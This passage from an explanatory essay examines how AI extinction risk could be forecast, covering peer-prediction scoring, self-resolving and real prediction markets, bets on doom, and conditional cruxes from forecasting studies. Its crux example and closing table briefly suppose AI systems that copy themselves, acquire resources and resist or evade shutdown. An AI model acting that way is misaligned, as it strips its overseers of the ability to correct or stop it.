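| Information score | ln(0.40/0.250) = 0.47 | ln(0.60/0.736) = −0.20 |
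| Prediction score | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 0.46 | −0.31 |

The experts who said yes earn more, even though they are in the minority, because their answer was more common than the panel expected.

Truthful answers can earn the highest expected score because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the answer is yes expects 35% of the panel to agree. If she knew that the panel's average prediction was about 25%, she would expect an information score of roughly ln(0.35/0.25), or 0.34, for saying yes and −0.12 for saying no. An expert who believes the answer is no would expect about −0.22 for saying yes and 0.08 for saying no.

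The proof requires a large panel whose members start with the same beliefs and differ only because they have seen different evidence. Lehmann notes that respondents in published datasets often seem to start from very different beliefs. The scheme also needs a list of answers, so an organiser would have to divide the probability of extinction into ranges.

The truth serum can produce strange results. Lehmann describes a study by Zhou and colleagues that used it for long-term forecasts of energy prices. Experts who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11% to 25%, or by more than 50%, would have received high positive scores, while those who predicted a rise of 26% to 50% would have received a negative one. A sensible measure of accuracy would not penalise the middle forecast while rewarding those on both sides of it.

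### Markets that settle themselves

An ordinary prediction market pays traders only after the outcome is known. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that can pay them without the organiser learning the outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each forecast, there is a fixed chance that the market closes. If that chance is 5%, the market lasts for 20 traders on average, and nobody knows in advance who will be last.

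The last trader's forecast then takes the place of the outcome. Earlier traders gain if they moved the forecast towards it and lose if they moved it away. If the final forecast is q, a trader who changed the forecast from a to b receives

q ln(b/a) + (1 − q) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

Suppose a trader raises the forecast from 2% to 5% and the market closes at 10%. The formula gives the trader a score of 0.064, which is worth $64 if the organiser pays $1,000 per point of score. If the market had instead closed at 2%, the trader would have lost $12.

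The last few traders receive a flat fee because a trader near the end might otherwise profit by misleading the next one, whose forecast could settle the market. For earlier traders, the final forecast is a reasonable substitute for the truth because it includes a lot of information that arrived after they made their own forecasts.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that traders who expect everyone else to be honest do best by being honest too. The proof assumes that all traders are perfectly rational, care only about their expected earnings, and know this about each other. They must also start from the same beliefs, and different private evidence must lead to different forecasts, so that later traders can work out what earlier ones knew. Each trader's evidence must also be independent of everyone else's, given the true outcome.

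It is doubtful that forecasters of AI risk start from the same beliefs or draw on independent evidence. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from the same beliefs can't keep disagreeing once their probabilities are common knowledge, but participants in the 2022 tournament disagreed for months. Forecasters also read many of the same papers, so a mistake in an influential argument can mislead many of them at once.

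Under this design, traders earn nothing from the scoring formula if they all repeat the opening forecast. But a trader can still profit from a false forecast. If one trader raises the forecast from 2% to 50% and everyone afterwards repeats 50%, that trader earns $1,273 at the same rate, provided the market doesn't close too soon. Later traders who expect the others to keep repeating 50% would lose money by correcting it.

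### What if everyone is wrong?

All of these schemes reward people by comparing their answers with other people's, so a mistake that everyone makes can be rewarded as well as the truth. In the COVID-19 study, the forecasters' median estimate of American deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but the reported total was just under 379,000. If both teams' medians were near 280,000, someone who correctly expected 379,000 would have earned less by saying so.

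The higher figure was close to the forecasters' 75th percentile, so they hadn't ruled it out. Their median forecast for 2021, about 110,000 deaths, was further off, since the country had already reported almost 317,000 by late September.

For extinction, the choice of panel could determine which forecast people are paid to give. Someone paid to predict the forecast of the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament has a reason to write 0.38%, even if they believe the AI experts' 3%.

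Karger and colleagues argue that forecasters have little reason to expect bias from a panel with a strong record. But the superforecasters' record is mostly on short-range questions, and the two camps disagree partly about whether it carries over to forecasts for 2100.

Published estimates make it easier for forecasters to agree without thinking. After the tournament, anyone could find the estimates of 0.38% and 3% with a quick search, and forecasters who expect others to look them up can match those others' answers by copying one of the figures.

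Two friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers and skip the work. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership secret or using more than two teams. People can also coordinate without agreeing in advance. In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, online workers repeatedly played a simple game that paid them based on each other's reports. They soon settled on false reports that paid more than honest ones, while workers on a flat fee were more truthful. Lehmann cautions that this game was unusually easy to exploit and that telling the truth took no effort, which favoured the flat fee.

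No scoring formula based only on the answers can rule this out completely. If everyone in the truth serum example gave the opposite of their real answer and reversed their predictions to match, all 100 experts would receive the same scores.

Some schemes reduce the effect of individual errors. Proxy scoring compares each person's forecast with an average of everyone's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than a typical individual's. Surrogate scoring treats other people's answers as noisy versions of the truth, uses many questions to estimate how noisy they are, and corrects the scores accordingly. Both help when people make different mistakes, but neither can detect a mistake shared by the whole group.

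Choice-matching, proposed by Cvitanić and colleagues, lets real outcomes affect the payment. Respondents answer two questions, only the second of which can be checked. Their pay depends partly on how well people who gave the same answer to the first question did on the second. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe should also expect people who share that view to make better forecasts about AI, and so has a reason to answer the first question honestly.

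Choice-matching works only if people's beliefs about the two questions are correlated. Zawojska and Krawczyk tested it in Warsaw by pairing the value people placed on new solar panels with how much they would give to reforestation. Only 54% of respondents thought the two were positively related, and 25% thought they were negatively related. The problem could be just as serious for AI risk, because the most worried participants in the 2022 tournament did not make extreme short-range forecasts. If more and less worried forecasters expect to do equally well on the checkable question, neither group has a financial reason to answer the unverifiable one honestly.

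### Do these rewards make people work harder?

A scheme may encourage people to look for the truth even if it can't identify the truth itself. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), which Lehmann describes. Participants guessed which of two boxes of coloured marbles the experimenters had chosen. They could draw a marble from the chosen box as a clue, but only if they did an extra unpaid task.

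Participants who bet on the correct box did the most extra tasks. Those who bet on other people's answers did fewer, and those paid a flat fee did the fewest. Doing more tasks led to better guesses. Unlike many researchers in this field, the experimenters fully explained how the payments worked.

Most tests of the Bayesian truth serum simply tell people that honest answers will earn the most. In a study by Weaver and Prelec, people asked what share of their earnings they would donate said 77%. Those also told that the scoring rewarded honesty said 47%, close to the 44% given by people who had to donate real money. Because people didn't know the scoring formula, the result may show only that they believed what they were told. The assurance also isn't strictly true, because honesty earns the most only if the other respondents are honest and the proof's assumptions hold.

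The evidence for self-settling markets is weaker. In an experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), participants traded play money on the share of black balls in an urn. Markets that closed at a random time and paid according to the final price were as accurate as ordinary ones. But many participants failed a test on the rules, so they may not have known that the two kinds of market differed. An earlier study by Slamka and colleagues, with only 78 participants, found that self-settling markets were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

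The experiment most relevant to extinction may be a 2025 study of unlikely events by Atanasov and colleagues. Lehmann reports that forecasts were more accurate under proxy scoring than under a flat fee, and about as accurate as under the Brier score. This suggests that scoring forecasters against each other can work for small probabilities, at least when they have something to learn from.

That condition is the main obstacle to applying these results to extinction. Each extra marble gives evidence about which box is right, and someone forecasting the temperature in Sydney can look up earlier years. A forecaster who spends another week on extinction will find more arguments, but no record of similar cases to show which are reliable. More effort may make the forecast better informed without making it more accurate. Karger and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 proposal to use reciprocal scoring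 for existential risks that the gains in information may be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead.

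## Can a prediction market put a price on catastrophe?

Ordinary prediction markets pay traders according to what happens, so nobody has to choose a panel whose judgments traders must match. Unlike an election contract, though, a contract on an AI catastrophe may come due when its buyers are dead, and any survivors may have waited decades for their money.

### The payout problem

Take a contract that pays $1 if an event E happens. Call extinction X, and suppose that nobody collects anything if X comes first. A trader who buys at price p gains 1 − p if E happens and humanity survives, and loses p if E doesn't happen and humanity survives. The futures with extinction drop out of the calculation, because money would be useless there whether the trader had put it in the contract or in a savings account. The trader breaks even when

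P(E and not X) × (1 − p) = P(not E and not X) × p,

which gives

p = P(E and not X) / P(not X) = P(E given not X).

The fair price is therefore the probability of E given that humanity survives, which can differ from the overall probability of E.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if governments sign a treaty on AI, and there is a 50% chance that they will. The risk of extinction before the contract pays is 10% with the treaty and 40% without it. Of 100 equally likely futures, humanity survives in 45 of the 50 with the treaty and 30 of the 50 without it. The treaty exists in 45 of the 75 futures with survivors, so the contract is worth 60 cents, and anyone who reads that price as a probability will overestimate the treaty's chances by ten percentage points.

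If E is extinction itself, it happens in none of the futures with survivors, so the fair price is zero whether the risk is one in a million or 90%. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* points out that a "yes" bet on extinction can never win, so traders have a reason to bet only on "no". For the same reason, relative bond prices don't reflect the risk of extinction.

The formula assumes that the trader would otherwise have saved the money. Someone who would have spent it on a holiday gives up that holiday even in futures that end in extinction, so they should pay only 45 cents for the treaty contract.

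For contracts that end within a year or so, the distortion is usually small. If the chance of extinction this year were as high as 3%, and some event would cut it to 0.2%, a contract on that event would trade at about 10.3 cents instead of 10 if the event had a 10% chance of happening. The distortion disappears if the contract pays before the danger arrives. A contract on whether a company will release a certain model pays on the day of the release, even if the model kills everyone a year later.

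A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity leaves most traders alive, so a contract on it has some value. But the exchange, the banks and the currency also have to survive. Suppose the catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening, and if it does, a trader has a 90% chance of living through it and the exchange has a 50% chance of still being able to pay. A contract that pays $1 is then worth a little over 2 cents. If the survivors are much poorer, each dollar they collect matters more to them, which raises the contract's value by an amount nobody can estimate well.

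### The waiting problem

Suppose everyone agrees that a disaster has a 2% chance of happening by the end of 2050, about 24 years away, and that both the traders and the exchange would survive it. If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a guaranteed dollar at the end of 2050 is worth 39 cents today. A "no" contract that pays $1 then has a 98% chance of paying, so it is worth 38 cents. A "yes" contract for $1 is worth 0.8 cents, or about 1.3 cents if the exchange pays as soon as the disaster happens.

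One "yes" and one "no" together always pay $1, so when "yes" trades at 30 cents, "no" costs 70. A trader who knows that 30% is absurd would have to pay 70 cents for something worth 38. Buying "no" is profitable only when "yes" costs more than 62 cents, and buying "yes" only when it costs less than about 1 cent. A few enthusiasts can set the price anywhere in between, and no sensible investor will correct it. A trader could buy "no" at 70 cents hoping to resell it at 80 next year, but this works only if the next buyer makes an equally poor investment.

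An exchange can narrow this band by investing the dollar behind each pair of contracts and giving the interest to the winner. If it pays 3.5% a year, "no" is worth 87 cents and "yes" 1.8 cents, so traders will correct any price above about 13 cents. If it pays the full 4%, the band closes and the price should settle at 2 cents. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in 2024, and Polymarket introduced a similar reward for some long-dated markets in 2025. But traders can't count on receiving interest all the way to 2050, because an exchange can cut the rate at any time, and interest doesn't address the payout problem.

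Private bettors can link the stake to the stock market so that they don't give up investment returns while they wait. In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Fox announced a bet with the economist Robin Hanson about which kind of human-level AI will first control more computing power than humans do. Hanson wins if it is software copied from human brains, and Fox wins if it is anything else. The loser will owe whatever $3,000 invested in an S&P 500 fund at the time of the bet is worth when the bet is settled. The bet is void if its terms no longer make sense by then.

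### What the current prices show

Kalshi and Polymarket appear to have no contract on an AI catastrophe. A typical AI contract on Polymarket concerns something much less drastic, such as whether an AI will be charged with a crime. Accrue's *Will AI be charged with a crime before 2027?* shows a total volume of $38,000 for that contract in July 2026, with no trades in the previous 24 hours.

The long-range questions are on Metaculus, whose forecasts aren't market prices, and on Manifold, where anyone can create a market and people bet with a play currency called mana. Accrue's *Manifold Creator* lists a Manifold market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100. In June 2026 the market stood at 14%, with 814 traders and a volume of 4.2 million. The page labels that volume as dollars, although Manifold bets are in mana.

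Forecasts on Metaculus are much lower. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) covers extinction from any cause, and its forecast was 1% in November 2025. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) uses the same survivor threshold as the 2022 tournament, and its forecast was 2% in October 2025.

| Event before 2100 | Site and date | Figure | Participants |
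|---|---|---|---|
| AI wipes out humanity | Manifold, June 2026 | 14% | 814 |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | Metaculus, October 2025 | 2% | 76 |
| Humans go extinct, any cause | Metaculus, November 2025 | 1% | about 1,700 |
| Population falls by at least 10% within five years, any cause | Metaculus, November 2025 | 35% | 413 |

The 14% can't be read as a probability. A trader who thinks it far too high can buy "no" for 86 mana and receive 100 in 2100, a return of about 0.2% a year, when other markets on the same site pay out within weeks. If traders wanted a 4% return, they could leave a "yes" price as high as 94% uncorrected. The payout problem should push the price towards zero, but hardly anyone has a reason to bet on "no". A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, a post that advertised a set of such markets, described them as polls in which people vote with play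 money.

The Metaculus figures are also hard to reconcile. If AI has a 2% chance of reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, and the chance of extinction from all causes is 1%, then some people must still be alive in 2100 in at least half of the cases where AI does this. Metaculus rounds the figures it displays, so the real discrepancy could be small. But different people answered the two questions, and nobody can profit from the inconsistency, as a trader could in liquid markets that paid out next month.

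A commenter on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* found a bigger inconsistency. The commenter took five Metaculus forecasts: weak general AI arriving by the start of 2027 (50%), superintelligence following within three years (48%), the transition going badly (50%), an AI catastrophe killing at least 95% of people (75%), and extinction following a loss that large (40%). Multiplying these gives a 3.6% chance of extinction from AI by about 2030, but Metaculus at the time gave a 1.4% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100. The commenter warned that the steps don't fit together exactly and that treating them as independent probably makes the result too low.

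Combining two forecasts gives a rough probability of an AI catastrophe at the 10% threshold. Forecasters on another Metaculus question put the chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to AI at 27%. Multiplying this by the 35% in the table gives about 9%. That is between the 2.13% that superforecasters gave and the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, and above the 5% from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel in 2026. The calculation assumes that both questions define catastrophe the same way.

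### Thin trading and jokes

A market is accurate only if well-informed people trade in it. Asterisk reports that the weekly contracts Kalshi listed on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations in 2021 attracted about $8,000 each on average. A week before the Omicron variant hit, traders gave a 3% chance that Germany would report more than 35,000 cases in the last week of December, and it did.

Markets on AI catastrophe are thinner still. A Manifold market on when a rogue AI might cause at least a million deaths had eight traders and a volume of 338 mana in February 2026. Its prices added up to a 3% chance before 2030 and a 36% chance before 2050. In March 2025, an earlier Manifold market with seven traders gave a 5% chance that AI would kill more than 5% of humanity, or about 400 million people, before 2030. That should be less likely than a million deaths, but its price was higher. Because the two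 prices came from so few traders and were recorded 11 months apart, the comparison mainly shows that neither is very informative.

Manifold says its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. That accuracy is useful for an election, but a four-point error is twice the size of a 2% risk. Even if the claim is accurate, it doesn't show that its forecasts can distinguish a 0.4% risk from a 3% risk.

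Some of these markets are partly or wholly jokes. One on Kendiukhov's list is about whether an AI that wipes out humanity will resolve the relevant markets correctly. Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* had Anthropic at 55% and OpenAI at 48% in May 2026, after nine people had traded. Nobody expects to collect on such a bet, so the prices may reflect traders' opinions of the companies, or just a wish to take part.

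### Who decides what happened?

Even when traders survive to collect, they can disagree about how a contract should be settled. Kalshi had a contract on whether Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of office by a certain date. When reports emerged in February 2026 that he had been killed, many traders expected "yes" to win. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that Kalshi instead settled the contract, which had drawn about $21.7 million in trading, at the last price before his death. Kalshi cited an exception for deaths in the market's rules and added the exception to its general rulebook days later. *Kalshi Launches Ad Campaign Saying It Bans Insider Trading* reports that it also returned fees and reimbursed traders who might have lost money. A similar market on Polymarket counted his death as a "yes".

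Under a rule like Kalshi's, a catastrophe contract would barely reward a correct forecast. If "yes" last traded at 3 cents before the disaster, someone who had bought it at 2 cents would gain one cent. According to Astral Codex Ten's column *Mantic Monday*, traders now use the word "rulescuck" for someone who predicted an event correctly but lost the bet on a technicality.

An AI catastrophe would raise more technicalities than most events, because the judge has to decide whether AI caused it. Manifold's market on a million deaths from rogue AI requires that the AI's actions were unexpected and that its operators couldn't reasonably have predicted them. It excludes incidents in which operators knew of the risks and ignored them. If a company warned that its model might help to spread a lethal virus, released it anyway, and the model then helped to spread one that killed a million people,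 the market could still resolve "no".

By contrast, the extinction market for 2030 has an odd way for "yes" to pay out. Only biological humans count under its rules, so if everyone had uploaded their minds to computers by then, "yes" would win and the uploaded traders could collect. In principle, a careful trader should price "yes" on that possibility alone.

### Could traders cause the disaster they bet on?

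In July 2026 US regulators allowed Kalshi to list contracts on flight cancellations. Fortune's *Kalshi tiptoes back into canceled flight markets with JFK airport wager* (2026) reports that people on social media warned that someone could force an airport to shut in order to win. Kalshi paused the plan, then listed a narrower contract on whether more than half the flights into New York's John F. Kennedy airport would be cancelled on two days in October.

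A prediction market could give someone a reason to cause the disaster they bet on. This worry applies to smaller disasters that a market could pay out on, such as a cyberattack that kills 50 people, but not to human extinction, which would make the winnings worthless. Under Fox's post, one commenter predicted that a large reward for catastrophe would soon lead somebody to cause one. Another replied that financial markets already offer such a reward, since anyone can buy oil futures and blow up a pipeline, and that terrorists hadn't financed themselves this way. The reply is fair for large contracts on events that are hard to cause, but a cyberattack is much easier to carry out quietly than an attack on a pipeline.

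It is easier to manipulate a market's price than the event traders are betting on. A campaigner who wants AI to look dangerous, or a company that wants it to look safe, could move the price in a market with eight traders for almost no money. In a busy market, other traders would profit by pushing the price back. Here they would have to wait until 2100 for that profit, so correcting the price isn't worth their time.

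### What US law allows

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates event contracts in the United States. It can ban a contract that involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, activity that breaks federal or state law, or something similar, but the list doesn't include death by itself. According to National Law Review's *Game Plan or Game Changer?* (2026), the commission must also find that the particular contract is against the public interest before banning it. In June 2026, the commission proposed rules that define when a contract "involves" one of these activities, list the factors it will weigh, and set a 90-day review.

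The commission approved the final rule on 4 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect 60 days after publication, so it will not take effect before February 2027.

A contract on terrorists using AI to make a weapon would clearly fall within the statute's list. It is less clear whether a contract on mass deaths from an AI system that its developers had lost control of would involve terrorism, war or a crime. The CFTC also reminded exchanges in March 2026 that they may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, which could rule out many contracts on smaller disasters.

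The exchanges' own caution may matter more than the law. Kalshi now advertises that it bans markets on death. According to 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*, Polymarket ran a market on the detonation of a nuclear weapon for a few hours, with close to $1 million in trades, then withdrew it and removed the record of it from its site.

The philosopher Kenneth Boyd (2026) wants exchanges to extend their bans to bets on pandemics, earthquakes and measles cases. In *What's Wrong with Betting on Death and Destruction?*, he argues that even a bet against a disaster treats other people's lives as a way to make money. He doesn't weigh this moral harm against the lives that a good forecast might save. That omission matters little for extinction contracts, because their prices contain almost no information. But banning markets on smaller disasters could lose useful information.

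### Paying the winner in advance

One way round the payout problem is for the sceptic to pay first. The worried person gets the money while it is still useful and repays a larger sum if the world survives.

Suppose the sceptic pays $1 now and the worried person will repay R dollars in T years if humanity is still here. If money available now is worth (1 + r)^T times as much as the same sum in T years, and the chance of doom is p, the bet is fair when

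(1 + r)^T = R(1 − p), or p = 1 − (1 + r)^T / R.

The best-known example is a bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. By the usual account, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start of 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. With R = 2, T = 13 and a real interest rate of 3%, the break-even probability is 1 − 1.469/2, or about 27%. The bet should appeal to both men if Yudkowsky puts the risk above 27% and Caplan puts it below.

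The result depends heavily on the interest rate. At 2% the break-even probability is 35%, and at 5% it is 6%. For small risks the method fails. With a 3% chance of doom and an interest rate of 3%, a fair repayment would be $1.51 for each dollar, compared with $1.47 if there were no risk. Raising the interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point would have the same effect.

The bet is also equivalent to a loan at a real rate of about 5.5% a year. A bank loan wouldn't have to be repaid after the end of the world either, so someone who expects doom and can borrow at a lower rate should do that instead. Likewise, a sceptic who would otherwise have put the $100 in bonds should compare only the bet's return with the bonds' return. The 27% figure makes sense for people deciding whether to spend the money now or later, but not for people choosing between two ways of saving or borrowing it.

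It is hard to build a market on advance payment because the sceptic has to trust the other person to repay. Someone who expects the world to end by 2030 has little reason to set $200 aside. Caplan could rely on Yudkowsky's reputation, but an exchange that serves strangers would demand collateral. The worried traders would then have to deposit more money than they received, which defeats the purpose of paying them early.

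### Betting on what people will think later

Fox suggests betting on how people will bet in the future, when they are closer to the event and should know more. For example, a contract could pay according to the median expert estimate in 2035, so traders would wait less than ten years.

Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* takes this idea to an extreme. Its creator promises to ask philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and any superintelligences in 2100 what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. In September 2025 the market stood at 38%, with 17 traders. The price can be accurate because the market pays out in futures where people survive. But the experts will know that humanity survived, which may make the danger look smaller than it was. Traders also have to wait as long as for any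 other contract on 2100, and one commenter asked how the market should resolve if its creator is dead by then.

### Tickets to a refuge

Hanson has proposed a contract that pays out in shelter instead of money. An organisation builds a shelter and sells tickets that admit the holder if disaster strikes. Since a place in the shelter is most valuable when money is worthless, the ticket price can reflect a risk that the prices of ordinary contracts don't.

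Suppose a buyer would value a place in a working shelter at $1 million during a disaster, and a one-year ticket sells for $500. If the buyer thinks there is a 25% chance of getting inside and surviving there, the price implies a yearly risk of 0.2%. If the buyer thinks that chance is only 5%, the same price implies a risk of 1%. An economist would need to know how much buyers trust the shelter to calculate the risk from the ticket price.

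Fox notes that tickets are useful only if shelters help against the disaster, the holder has time to reach one, and the guards still honour tickets when it happens. Nuclear war might meet these conditions, but they probably wouldn't hold for the AI catastrophes that people fear most. An AI that kills everyone at once leaves no time to travel, and one that hunts down survivors can find the shelter. People who expect either would pay nothing for a ticket, so their fear wouldn't affect the price. Nobody would go to a shelter if humans permanently lost control without mass death.

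Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on existential risk, argues in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* that all such schemes have a deeper problem, because markets penalize people who overestimate a rare disaster but hardly ever penalize those who underestimate it. Someone who buys tickets every year because they expect doom slowly loses money, while someone who sells them too cheaply makes a profit every year until the disaster happens. If the true risk is 1% a year, the seller has a 74% chance of getting through 30 years without a disaster. The pessimists end up with less money to trade with and the optimists with more, so the price drifts down even if the pessimists are right.

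### Markets on smaller disasters

Armstrong's remedy is a market in near misses, such as large meteors that pass between the Earth and the Moon, conventional wars involving nuclear powers, and accidents with nuclear or biological materials. These events happen repeatedly and leave traders alive to collect their winnings. Traders who underestimate them lose money often enough to learn or run out of funds. Anyone using the market would still need a way to convert the rate of near misses into a probability of catastrophe.

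Traders could bet on AI disasters of increasing size, such as a thousand, a million and ten million deaths, and an analyst could extend the trend to larger ones. In wars and epidemics, each tenfold increase in the number of deaths cuts the chance by a roughly constant factor. Two or three liquid markets would be enough to estimate that factor.

The estimated probability of a catastrophe depends heavily on how quickly the chance falls as the death toll rises. Suppose the 36% chance of a million deaths from rogue AI before 2050 is right, even though it comes from only eight people betting mana, a play currency. A catastrophe at the 10% threshold kills at least 800 million people, which is almost three tenfold increases from a million. If each tenfold increase halves the chance, the probability of a catastrophe is about 4.8%. If each cuts it to a tenth, the probability is about 0.045%, more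 than 100 times lower.

The trend also may not continue. It would fail if an AI capable of deliberately killing a million people could usually kill everyone, as a commenter on Manifold's market about the death of 5% of humanity roughly argued. The trend would also fail if early disasters led governments to impose strict rules, as some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect, because the largest disasters would then be rarer than the trend implies. Markets on smaller disasters can't show which is more likely, since the disagreement is about events larger than any they cover.

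## Can questions that resolve soon stand in for the catastrophe question?

Markets on smaller disasters are of little use for estimating the risk of a catastrophe unless someone knows how the two risks are related. Researchers can ask forecasters about that relationship. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI has killed a thousand people by 2030. A question that resolves sooner is a crux if its answer would change someone's estimate of the catastrophe risk. People who disagree about the risk by 2100 can use cruxes to say in advance what would change their minds.

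### How to value a crux

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself to other computers and resist attempts to shut it down. If that happens, she would raise her estimate to 13%, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 3%. Her answers are consistent, because 0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 3% = 5%. If this weighted average were more than 5%, she would expect the news to raise her estimate, so her estimate should already be higher.

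On average, her estimate will change by

0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 points.

If she learned for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, her estimate would go to 100% or 0%, an average change of 0.05 × 95 + 0.95 × 5 = 9.5 points. By this measure, the crux is about a third as informative as knowing the answer.

Counting points gives little weight to changes in small probabilities. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, argue that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. They therefore measure how much the answer to a crux would improve a forecaster's expected logarithmic score. If her estimate is p now and q once she knows the answer, her expected improvement is

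q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The value of the crux is the average improvement over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer is. In the example, the improvement is 0.048 if an AI system resists shutdown and 0.005 if none does, for an average of 0.013. The oracle would be worth 0.199, so the crux is worth only 6.8% of the maximum. This is much less than a third because a forecaster at 3% or 13% would still be far from sure what will happen.

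A good crux also has to be reasonably likely to happen. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to news that would raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. People with very low estimates therefore can't expect to change them much, whatever the question.

### Conditional trees

Most questions on forecasting sites are there because people find them interesting, whether or not the answers help estimate a larger risk. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find more useful questions by interviewing three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk for about an hour each.

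Interviewees first gave their probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They then named events that would change this estimate substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Most interviews followed one path towards disaster through three dates, originally 2030, 2050 and 2070. At each date, the interviewee chose an event and gave a new probability of extinction, assuming the event had happened.

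The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch shows how much an event raises or lowers the chance of what follows. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, vaccination halves a person's risk of infection and exposure then multiplies it by 3.5, so a vaccinated person who has been exposed has 1.75 times the original risk.

Question writers turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions with precise resolution rules, and adjusted the thresholds so that the answers weren't obvious in advance. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of extinction risk. McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value, and compared 13 of them with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

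Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference. Among later questions they were eleven times as informative, but there were so few questions that the difference could be due to chance. The comparison is a little unfair to the forecasting sites, which don't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction. Still, it shows that popularity is a poor guide to which questions to watch.

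Even the best question was worth only 6.3% of the maximum. It asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet with an ineffective response. That event is already a step toward the catastrophe, and forecasters would have to wait until 2050 for the answer. The best question for 2030 scored 3.6%. It asked whether AI systems would deprive part of a country's population of basic freedoms, for example by keeping at least 5% of voters from taking part in a national election. No popular question scored above 0.3%.

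The superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm. The experts also valued questions about how capable AI would become and whether developers had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This difference is only suggestive because there were eight superforecasters and most of the experts sampled were worried, but a larger project found the same pattern.

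### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why and agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, after the 2022 tournament ended with experts and superforecasters still far apart.

Eleven of the project's 22 participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other 11 were worried AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the participants debated online and met one opponent at a time on video calls, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

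The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The debate produced little of this small convergence. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a fact about the past, which was that modern humans' record of driving related species extinct was less bleak than the participant had thought.

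Severin Field's survey of AI experts left open whether people give low estimates because they haven't encountered the arguments. The collaboration is some evidence against that explanation, at least for superforecasters. The sceptics read a long series of essays on why AI may be dangerous, and most of them questioned AI risk experts in three seminars, yet their median estimate hardly moved. By the end, both sides could summarise most of each other's arguments, but a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' account left out the worried group's first argument, that human survival requires many things to go right.

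The definition of the catastrophe wasn't the main problem either. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median was 1% and the other group's was 32%. The sceptics thought this more likely than an existential catastrophe, but the two groups were still 31 percentage points apart.

### The strongest cruxes

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions to forecast in about ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. The table gives the median answers for some of them. Before considering any crux, the sceptics put the risk at 0.1% and the worried group put it at 25%.

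| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Worried: chance | Worried: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Two AI disasters, the second at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
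| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
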